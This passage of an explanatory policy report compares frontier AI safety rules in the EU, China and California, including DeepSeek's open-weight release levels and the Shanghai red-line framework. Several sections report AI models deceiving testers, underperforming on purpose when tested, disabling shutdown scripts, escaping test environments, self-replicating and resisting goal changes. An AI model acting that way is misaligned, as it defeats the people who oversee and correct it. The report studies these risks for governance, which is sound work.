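| Serious incident report | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing required |

Measure 10.2 requires public summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary of a model report if the model is similarly safe or safer, or a summary of its framework if all its models are similarly safe or safer. The measure doesn't say who decides whether a summary is necessary, so the company makes the first judgment. It could publish nothing, arguing that the AI Office already has everything needed to assess the risk. Independent researchers could reply that they need at least a summary to assess the risk themselves.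 California's rule is simpler because every large developer must publish the framework itself, with limited redactions.

Developers send so much of their reporting only to the AI Office that the Code depends heavily on the office's ability to read it critically. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting praised the office's staff but thought there were too few of them. They recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, later raised a similar concern in an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

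### What changed in 2026

The main change in 2026 was that the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that new models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could demand information, model access or recalls only from 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Code's text did not change, and in September 2026 the Commission was still offering the July 2025 version. Uuk reported that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

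### Who has signed, and who has not

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The list had 28 names in April. Eight small firms had since left and one had joined, while the large developers all remained. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many frameworks exist, because companies without a systemic-risk model may sign too.

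xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore write a Code framework for its covered models, but has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The refusal doesn't free Meta from Article 55, so for any covered model it must satisfy the AI Office by other means.

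No Chinese company is on the list. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed the Seoul pledge, are absent, and so are DeepSeek and Alibaba. Article 55 still applies to any of them that places a covered model on the EU market, even if the model has open weights.

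## What have Chinese companies pledged since 2024, and does any of it bind them?

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and a slightly longer set followed in July 2025. Both sets are voluntary, and neither includes a commitment to write a frontier safety framework. No Chinese law in force in 2026 requires one either. Chinese developers do have binding duties, but these mostly concern services offered to the public.

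### Six promises in December 2024

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) consist of six promises, which the preamble presents as industry self-regulation.

| Promise | What the company undertakes | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organisation | Name a person responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team, define "realistic" risk baselines, and take suitable precautions when it releases open-source models | What a baseline measures, and what follows if a model crosses it |
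| Model testing | Have specialists attack each model before release or an update, and check large models' reasoning and their performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Which dangerous abilities to test for, and what counts as failing |
| Data security | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control access to it | Protection of the model's weights |
| Infrastructure security | Run regular trial break-ins and keep an emergency plan | Who receives reports of the weaknesses found |
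| Transparency | Disclose its safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and potential risks | The form, timing and detail of the disclosure |
| Frontier research | Study risks in new applications such as AI agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings | Whether the findings affect a release |

The signatories include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not joined the Seoul pledge, and Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which had joined it or soon would. They also include Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant, iFlytek, SenseTime and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance. Some signatories are companies that few people would call frontier developers, such as Megvii, known for facial recognition, and the security software company 360. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the first seventeen signatories.

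A signatory doesn't have to publish a framework. The transparency promise comes closest to requiring one, but a company could keep it with a paragraph in a model's documentation or its terms of service. The risk baselines look more like thresholds, but in the Chinese wording they are baselines that "fit actual needs", and each company decides what it needs. A baseline could be a rate of harmful answers or a list of banned topics, and the text doesn't link it to any action the company must take.

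None of the six promises commits a company to withhold a model. If the imaginary developer with the biology graduates had signed these Commitments instead of writing its own framework, it would have to attack its model before release, but it wouldn't have to test whether the model could help with weapons. Even if it ran the trial and the aided graduates did twice as well as the others, it could release the model without breaking any of the promises.

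Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the Chinese and Seoul pledges make similar promises on testing, transparency and internal organisation, sometimes in identical language. The Chinese pledge asks for more on data and infrastructure security, and has a line on open-source releases. The main difference is that it has none of the red lines around which the Seoul pledge is built. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI and would not overregulate it. The breadth of the membership may be another reason, since a threshold for help with pathogens would mean little to a facial recognition company.

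### What the 2025 version added

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, released a revised text called the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Despite its name, it is still a list of promises and doesn't commit anyone to write a frontier safety framework. The first five promises are almost unchanged, according to the bilingual text in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

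The sixth promise now commits companies to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk settings. A new seventh promise covers public education about AI and international cooperation, including sharing experience in assessing and reducing risks.

The addition on misuse brings the Chinese text closer to Western frameworks, although it doesn't name biological weapons, cyberattacks or any other specific danger. The revision also dropped the 2024 version's request that companies study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, along with the references to bias and discrimination. That request was the industry pledge's only mention of anything like loss of control, and it disappeared two months before the official guidance on the subject became more explicit.

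According to IT之家, the 2025 announcement included a plan for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that led the drafting, to work with the signatories to put the commitments into practice through disclosure and testing. This could let outsiders compare companies, but the commitments don't require any company to take part.

### Who stands behind the pledges

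CAICT links the two documents. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and runs the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry also guides. CAICT is also a member of the Association. Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT and is secretary-general of the Alliance, presented the 2025 text with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another of the ministry's research centres. The second pledge is thus a revision by largely the same people, which makes it weak evidence that a separate part of Chinese industry had reached the same view.

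The ministry's involvement gives the pledges more weight than their wording suggests. Singer points out that industry initiatives in China usually align closely with government priorities. In 2019 and 2020 the Alliance's working groups made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge, which became a basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 Commitments could also lead to binding rules, but two years later the government has not turned them into a regulation.

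Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe the Association as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit as a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Its leaders say that the government supports it. The three researchers find this claim credible but could not establish the exact relationship.

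In mid-2025 the Association, unlike the British institute, showed few signs of testing models or doing other regulatory work at home. Singer and colleagues concluded that it mainly represents China abroad and imposes no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers. Some of its members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models. They look for problems ranging from answers that might damage China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear.

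### The official guidance, from version 1.0 to 3.0

The official AI Safety Governance Framework comes from a different state body, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, in producing it. Despite its name, it isn't a frontier safety framework either, because it advises the whole AI sector and doesn't record what one developer will do.

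TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose is to promote consensus and coordinated efforts on AI safety among governments, companies, researchers and others, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework sorts risks by where they arise but does not grade their severity. The law firm DLA Piper contrasts this with the EU AI Act in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), but notes that TC260 briefly proposes future rules based on risk levels.

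Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 15 September 2025, added principles for grading risks (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) thought it showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (14 September 2026), proposes grading risks by a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, among other things, and matching the response to the grade. The same model might therefore get a low grade in a small company's note-taking app and a high one in a power grid's control room.

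Frontier safety frameworks, by contrast, mostly set their thresholds by a model's abilities. The Chinese method suits a regulator that oversees thousands of applications, but it is hard to apply to open-weight models. A developer can measure a model's abilities before releasing it for download, but can't know where or how widely people will use it.

The treatment of loss of control has changed the most across the three versions. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), version 1.0 said it could not be ruled out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control.

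Version 3.0 describes as current some of the dangers that earlier versions placed in the future. TC260 lists deceiving testers, hiding real abilities and refusing a user's instructions among the risks of existing models. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, did worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. In the preface, the committee adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and might develop faster than humans can foresee or control. It also calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risk.

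Even so, the committee describes innovation and development as the first priority, and the document doesn't bind anyone. In an interview with the state broadcaster, printed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng agreed that it is not mandatory but said regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. Wen also expected companies that follow it to win more customer trust.

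It is uncertain how well anyone could apply the yardstick. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), one of the bodies that helped to write version 3.0 described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But an official from the regulator's technical centre said in the same report that China still lacked routine professional testing of safeguards and testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components.

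TC260's more specific documents have a similar status. Its September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies sort incidents into four severity levels and tell companies to notify regulators of significant ones. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, found that the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the committee's practice guides as practical guidance rather than binding regulation.

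### What Chinese law does require

China has no rule on frontier safety frameworks, but it does regulate AI. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Carr (2026) objects to the idea that China would be a late and difficult entrant to a system that America has yet to build, because China already has extensive rules on assessment, filing and technical standards. The objection is fair, but most of these rules regulate something other than the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

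China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public must keep the output within China's content rules. If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator. A company can't lawfully launch a public chatbot without meeting these duties. But the filing goes to the state and covers a particular service, so it doesn't give the public an account of how the company would handle a model that could help someone make a nerve agent.

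The final version of the rules also applies only to services available to the public and excludes research and development (Teng, 2023). Chinese legal and industry experts, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, later wrote in *Science* that Chinese regulation focuses on service providers and exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. According to AI Safety in China, they saw the exemptions as good for innovation but recommended more caution with frontier models, because people could misuse open models to cause extreme harm.

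A Chinese developer that uses a powerful model only internally, or publishes its weights without running a public service, may not have to file anything under China's generative AI rules, though general criminal and cybersecurity laws still apply. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers both internal use and the publication of weights.

Under measures that China finalised in 2023, some AI projects need an ethics review during research and development, according to an early issue of AI Safety in China. This is the existing duty that most resembles part of a frontier safety framework, because someone must consider the risks before a product exists. But it applies to individual projects and doesn't require the company to set risk thresholds for its models or publish its method.

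Newer government texts still don't require companies to publish a frontier safety framework. The revised Cybersecurity Law, which China adopted in October 2025, includes an article on AI that commits the state to improve ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring. AI Safety in China concluded that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Straits Times reported that the guidelines call on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and name "operational loss of control" as a risk. The guidelines come closer to frontier safety than the filing rules do, but their subject is the control of agents.

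A general AI law could change this. A Chinese foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into one. Several groups of legal scholars have written model laws, and *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) still described the texts under discussion in October as expert drafts.

### How far the word "duty" fits

Chinese companies are legally bound by the filing, content and ethics rules, but not by the frontier pledges. A regulator would have no specific rule to cite to punish a Chinese company for having no frontier safety framework. The few Chinese developers that have written one, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and DeepSeek, went beyond what Chinese law or either set of commitments called for.

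The pledges do bind companies in a looser sense. A company may find it harder to abandon a pledge drafted by a ministry's own think tank than a promise made only to its customers, and regulators can informally hold it to TC260's guidance. But this pressure works only if officials know what they want, and the pledges give them little to point to, since it is hard to accuse a company of ignoring a "realistic" baseline that it chose for itself.

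The courts may offer a more definite route. The Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion that makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A court could conceivably treat TC260's guidance, or a company's own pledge, as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. The pledge would then matter legally after someone had been harmed, but the company would still have no duty to publish a framework beforehand.

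No Chinese law requires companies to publish a safety framework, so for now a Chinese company is more likely to face that duty abroad. Alibaba and Tencent easily exceed the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. If either trains a model above the law's compute threshold and offers it in California, the state could argue that the company must publish a framework there.

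## What do the Chinese risk-management frameworks say?

Two Chinese texts contain the red lines that the industry pledges lack. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also develops models, and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 as a method any developer could use. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 refers to version 2.0 of that framework for its red lines and adds rules on when the company may publish a model's weights.

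### Four domains of risk

AI45Lab's web page *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risks into four domains by the source of the threat. Misuse comes from malicious people outside the company. Loss of control comes from the model's tendency to undermine human control, although the domain also covers people gradually giving up their oversight. Accidents come from an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgment, for instance in a power grid, where one failure can set off many others.

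The fourth domain, systemic risk, covers harm that arises when society's institutions don't fit the technology, such as mass unemployment that welfare systems were not built to handle. The term has a different meaning in the EU AI Act and DeepSeek's policy, where it includes cyberattacks and weapons.

### Environment, threat source and capability

Version 1.0 analyses each risk in terms of the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) used this method to assess the leading models of the time.

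The imaginary developer's trial with biology graduates shows why all three matter. The trial measures an enabling capability, the model's help with a hard laboratory step. The threat source might be a small group with some training that wants a weapon. The environment might be a website with filters and account bans, or the group's own computer running downloaded weights. The same capability and group pose a much higher risk on the group's own computer because the developer's filters are gone.

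The model itself can also be the threat source. A model that can copy itself to other machines is more dangerous if it tends to resist being shut down, and if it runs somewhere with access to those machines.

The Shanghai method combines the capability thresholds of most Western frameworks with the official Chinese guidance's attention to how and where people use a system. Developers must therefore make more guesses, because they can measure what a model can do but have to imagine who will use it and where. For open weights, the only safe assumption is that some users will be hostile and will run the model without filters.

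### Yellow lines and red lines

The framework sets two thresholds for a risk. A red line marks where the risk becomes intolerable, and a yellow line gives early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer may release it as usual with continued monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

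If the imaginary developer used this scheme, it might set the red line at its threshold ratio of 2 and the yellow line at a ratio of 1.5. The yellow line would serve the same purpose as Karnofsky's buffer.

Chen and colleagues found in July 2025 that no recent model had crossed a red line. The table shows their results beside the tests that AI45Lab lists for each area.

| Area | What the tests involve | Result in July 2025 |
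|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking exercises and autonomous attacks | No model past the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, and finding faults in laboratory protocols | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure, and deliberately poor performance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
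| Uncontrolled AI research | AI development outside the intended control | No model past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Ability and tendency to copy itself | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several models committing fraud together | No model past the red line |

These results cover models that their makers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to the danger in late 2026. They are more useful for seeing how the framework handles uncertainty. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not show that most models were safely in the green zone, and they thought any stronger claim would need a closer study of how an attack might happen. A developer with that result still has to decide whether to apply the yellow zone's stronger safeguards.

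None of the seven areas deals directly with accidents, although accidents are one of the framework's four domains. The laboratory can also put another company's model in the red zone, but it can't make that company stop. The red zone constrains a developer only if the developer adopts the framework for its own decisions.

### What changed in version 2.0

The laboratory followed version 1.0 with F1.5, an incremental update that assessed newer models. Version 2.0 probably appeared between April 2026, when AI45Lab still listed F1.5 as current, and December, when DeepSeek cited it. A likely occasion for its release was a forum on frontier AI safety in Shanghai on 19 July. 新浪科技's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reported that the forum released five pieces of work, on subjects including technical tools, grading standards and emergency plans, but did not name the framework among them.

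DeepSeek's use of version 2.0 is the clearest evidence of what it contains. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 观察者网, DeepSeek's red-line analysis draws on version 2.0 and covers five kinds of red line in four risk areas. The analysis still defines risks by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, the central method of version 1.0.

The change from seven areas to four is mostly a regrouping. DeepSeek's definition of loss of control covers deception, self-replication and the autonomous development of AI, which the laboratory tested separately in 2025. Only collusion between models has no obvious place in the new list. The regrouping may be DeepSeek's own choice rather than a change in version 2.0.

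### DeepSeek's policy appears and disappears

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk management policy on its website on the evening of 3 December 2026. The summary describes an internal framework for assessing and managing the risks of the company's own models. DeepSeek had removed the summary by the next day, according to 观察者网, which worked from copies that readers had saved. 观察者网 gave no reason for the removal, and DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have withdrawn it.

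Publishing even briefly was a change for DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relayed a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had assessed the frontier risks of its models and had not released the results.

The summary opens with a defence of open weights. DeepSeek argues that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour, let users keep their data on their own machines, and make everyone less dependent on a single provider. It presents the policy as a way to manage the risks of publishing weights while keeping these benefits.

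DeepSeek's policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For weapons, DeepSeek considers whether a model makes any stage easier, from design and acquisition to release and spread. It defines manipulation and loss of control much as the EU Code does. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes a model resisting changes to its goals or seeking power.

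### Three questions about each model

Before a release, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas. It asks, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to use that capability, and whether the safeguards in the planned channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The second question distinguishes a model that could deceive its users from one that does. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek treats these as different cases because it thinks risk depends on a model's tendencies, resources and surroundings as well as its abilities. The distinction is sound for a model that stays on the company's servers but less reassuring for open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and change its tendencies.

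DeepSeek then combines the test results with a model of how the harm could happen. It records how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and what the AI model contributes to the risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists both a marginal and a cumulative contribution. Recording both makes sense because ten releases that each add a little risk may together add a lot.

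### Separate approval for service and weights

DeepSeek offers its models both as a service, through a website and an API, and as downloadable weights. The policy assesses these channels separately. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval for one does not cover the other, so DeepSeek could sell access to a model while keeping its weights private.

Every model that DeepSeek plans to publish as open weights must also go through the tests without the filters that protect the hosted service. This is the policy's most useful rule for an open-weight developer, because people who download the model won't have those filters. The tests are still milder than a real attack, because they leave the model's trained refusals in place and a determined attacker would try to remove those too.

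DeepSeek has three layers of safeguards. It screens its training data and trains the model to behave safely, puts filters around the hosted service, and takes separate measures for open weights. The open-weight measures include publishing information for people who build on the model, writing licence terms that cover the four risks, and watching for reports of trouble after release. The licence terms may not achieve much. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and a criminal would ignore a stricter licence.

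### How the levels work

DeepSeek assigns a model one of three levels in each risk area by comparing it with two groups of competing models. The first group is the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, and the second, called the frontier reference, is the world's leading models available only through a controlled interface.

Let *s* be the score of DeepSeek's model on tests in one risk area, *O* the score of the best open-weight model, and *F* the score of the frontier reference. Assuming that *O* is lower than *F*, the rule is:

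- **L1** if *s* < *O*. DeepSeek may offer the service and publish the weights once the model has passed the usual safety assessment.
- **L2** if *O* ≤ *s* < *F*. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis and meet further conditions before release.
- **L3** if *s* ≥ *F*. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the residual risk and the red line.

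At L2, DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly and prefer those that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data probably fits that description better than training the model to refuse. The company must also consider releasing the weights in stages, and its ethics committee must approve the release.

A model's overall ranking doesn't affect its risk level in a given area. A model that is mediocre at most things but scores 88 on biology tests, where the frontier reference scores 85, would be L3 for biological risk. That is enough to block the release of its weights unless the red-line analysis finds a margin.

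The formula will be less tidy in practice. Each risk area may have several tests, and someone has to decide how to combine them. The scores are comparable only if DeepSeek tries equally hard to get the best performance from every model. It can run open-weight rivals on its own machines without filters, but it can reach closed models only through interfaces that may refuse dangerous requests. Such refusals would lower *F* and make DeepSeek's own model more likely to count as L3, which errs on the side of caution. Putting less effort into testing its own model would make that model less likely to count as L3.

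The rule would also be ambiguous if an open-weight model overtook the closed ones, because *O* would then be higher than *F*, and a model that scored between them would fit the definitions of both L1 and L3.

### The same score at three dates

Because a model's level depends on rivals, it can fall even if the model doesn't change. As an invented example, suppose a DeepSeek model scores 82 out of 100 on tests of cyberattack ability.

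| Date | Best open-weight model (*O*) | Frontier reference (*F*) | DeepSeek's model (*s*) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| July 2027 | 70 | 90 | 82 | L2 |
| January 2028 | 85 | 95 | 82 | L1 |

In January 2027 the model beats every closed rival, so DeepSeek can't publish the weights without a safety margin. Six months later closed models have overtaken it, and it drops to L2. By January 2028 another company has published an open-weight model that scores 85. DeepSeek's model is now L1, and the company can publish it after an ordinary assessment, although its ability to attack computers hasn't changed.

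A reasonable argument for this is that once criminals can download a model that scores 85, withholding one that scores 82 protects hardly anyone. The rule therefore works as a delay, which can be valuable because a year gives software companies time to find and fix many of the flaws that such a model could exploit.

The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can take much longer than repairing software. It also assumes that the rival was right to publish. If every developer used the same rule, one careless release would lower the level of every weaker model, and companies could then publish weights that each would otherwise have withheld. If DeepSeek's own published models count as references, each strong model it releases also makes it easier to publish the next one of similar strength.

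### What the red-line analysis adds

The red-line analysis corrects for this because it measures how dangerous the model is rather than how it ranks. DeepSeek compares the residual risk in the planned channel with a fixed limit, which does not change when a rival releases a better model.

Suppose a model crosses the red line for cyberattacks if it lets a small criminal gang without an expert shut down a hospital's computers, and that such an attack takes ten steps. In January 2027 the model from the table is L3. If testers find that it can complete four of the ten steps without filters, DeepSeek can record a wide margin and publish the weights. If it can complete nine, the margin is thin and DeepSeek should withhold them. L3 therefore doesn't by itself rule out publishing the weights, and a model can lead the world in some area while still being far from the red line.

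The policy does not call for a red-line analysis at L1, so in January 2028 the model that can manage nine steps would go through only the ordinary assessment. DeepSeek will still not release any model whose residual risk it judges unacceptable, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that the company may then pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. But at L1, DeepSeek does not have to measure how close the model is to the red line before making that judgment.

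The required size of the margin is also unclear. 观察者网, 程 and Yicai Global report that it must be sufficient, while 凤凰网科技 mentions only a margin that the company has recorded internally, and neither wording gives a number. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its margin analyses, according to ChinaTechNews. An outsider could learn that DeepSeek found a margin at L3, but not whether the model could manage four steps or nine.

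### The ethics committee

DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee oversees the policy. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to release the weights of any model at L2 or above. The committee also reviews major changes to the policy and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, who come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may also invite outside experts.

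This gives a named committee the power to stop a release, which none of the Chinese industry pledges does. But its members all work for DeepSeek, and some come from teams whose work depends on releasing models. The policy partly makes up for this by keeping the staff who test a model organisationally separate from those who manage its release, so testers can report a bad result without answering to a manager with a launch date to meet. The committee could still publish the weights despite a bad result.

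### What the model cards will contain

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and a fuller technical report where appropriate. 程 lists the minimum contents, much of which is basic information such as the model's size, architecture, licence, intended uses and known limits. DeepSeek will also describe the training data and how it handled any personal information in it.

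The most important part for safety is a statement confirming that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy. It must name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside tests, and explain why DeepSeek decided to release the model. A reader could use it to check whether DeepSeek skipped a risk area or released a model despite a worrying result.

But readers can't repeat the assessment from a summary. The listed contents don't expressly include a model's level in each area or the scores of the rivals DeepSeek compared it with. The three numbers *s*, *O* and *F* would be enough to check the level, and DeepSeek could publish them without explaining how to carry out an attack.

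### Have other Chinese companies published a framework?

Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu), Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance do not appear to have published frontier safety frameworks. None of them is among the twelve developers on METR's December 2025 list, although the list is not limited to US companies and includes Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The list is a year old, so it may miss newer frameworks. But ChinaTechNews relays a description of DeepSeek's policy as China's first on frontier risk written specifically for open weights, which would be odd if a rival such as Alibaba already had one.

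The gap matters most for Z.ai and MiniMax, which promised a framework when they signed the Seoul pledge.

Two of the six companies, Alibaba and Tencent, have recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models before they publish weights, according to 观察者网. Such measures may make a model safer than a vague framework would, but they are not a framework, because they don't commit the company to act when a later model reaches a stated level of risk, or to hold that model back if the measures fail. Terms of use that forbid hacking and limits on who may have an account are not frameworks either, for the same reason.

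These companies can also affect the level DeepSeek's policy assigns to a model. Alibaba has published no red lines, but its open-weight models are among those that could set the score *O*, so it can move a DeepSeek model from L2 to L1 by releasing a stronger open-weight model.

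## Do the documents name the same risks and set the same limits?

SB 53, the EU Code and DeepSeek's policy all cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The Chinese industry commitments of December 2024 name no specific danger of this kind. None of the four texts specifies how much risk is unacceptable, so developers working from the same list can still set very different limits.

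CSIS found a similar pattern in a comparison, running to June 2026, of six American state bills, the Code, the Seoul pledge and a proposal by Anthropic for transparency rules. The nine texts largely agree that a developer should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess its models' risks and reduce them. They disagree on what to govern, including which models the rules cover, which risks count and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. The compute thresholds, for example, differ enough that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above California's and about fifteen more above only the European one. These are an outside group's estimates, and the true numbers are probably higher.

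CSIS did not examine any Chinese texts, and they complicate its finding. The 2024 Chinese commitments include loose promises on testing and disclosure but no framework, so including them weakens the agreement on how to govern. On which risks to govern, DeepSeek's list is closer to the EU's than California's is.

The table compares the four texts. DeepSeek took the summary of its policy offline within a day, so the last column relies on press reports of what the company published on 3 December 2026.

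| | SB 53 | EU Code | December 2024 commitments | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; loss of control | The same weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other risks the company identifies | No specific danger, only research into "uncontrollable elements" | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
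| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Significant impact" on the EU market, with no minimum | None stated | No fixed number; DeepSeek judges severity and likelihood |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company, which must justify them to the AI Office | The company, as "realistic" baselines | Rivals' scores determine the level; DeepSeek judges the distance to the red line |
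| Weight security | The company describes its protection of unreleased weights, with no minimum | Must stop at least criminal groups and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out | Not mentioned | Protection against theft and unauthorised release, at no stated level |
| External evaluation | Optional | Required, with two exceptions | Not required | No reported requirement; model cards summarise any outside results |
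| Internal use of models | The framework must cover it; confidential summaries go to the state, normally every three months | The risk must be acceptable for use as well as release | Not mentioned | No reported rule |
| When a limit is reached | The company does what its own framework promises | No development, release or use until the risk is acceptable | Nothing specified | No open weights at L3 without a safety margin; no release if residual risk is unacceptable |

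### Manipulation

Suppose a model runs thousands of fake accounts that persuade people in a dozen countries to refuse a vaccine, and several hundred of those people die over the following year. A signatory of the Code would have to assess the risk of such a campaign before release, and so would DeepSeek under its policy. A Californian developer could leave that risk out of its framework, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and persuading people to refuse a vaccine is not a kind of conduct that SB 53 lists.

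California's law does cover some manipulation. A model that deceives its developer to escape oversight counts as loss of control, and a model that blackmails people without human direction counts as extortion. In both cases, the possible harm must still be large enough to meet the law's threshold.

One argument for California's shorter list is that persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation, so a state that polices the boundary may end up judging political speech. A law limited to weapons, cyberattacks, crimes and loss of control avoids that problem. But omitting manipulation matters, because persuasion was the area in which the Shanghai researchers put most models in the yellow zone in 2025.

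### Internal use

A developer often has a model for weeks or months before its customers do. During that time, its staff may use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Of the documents, SB 53 covers this period most directly, through the framework and confidential summaries it requires.

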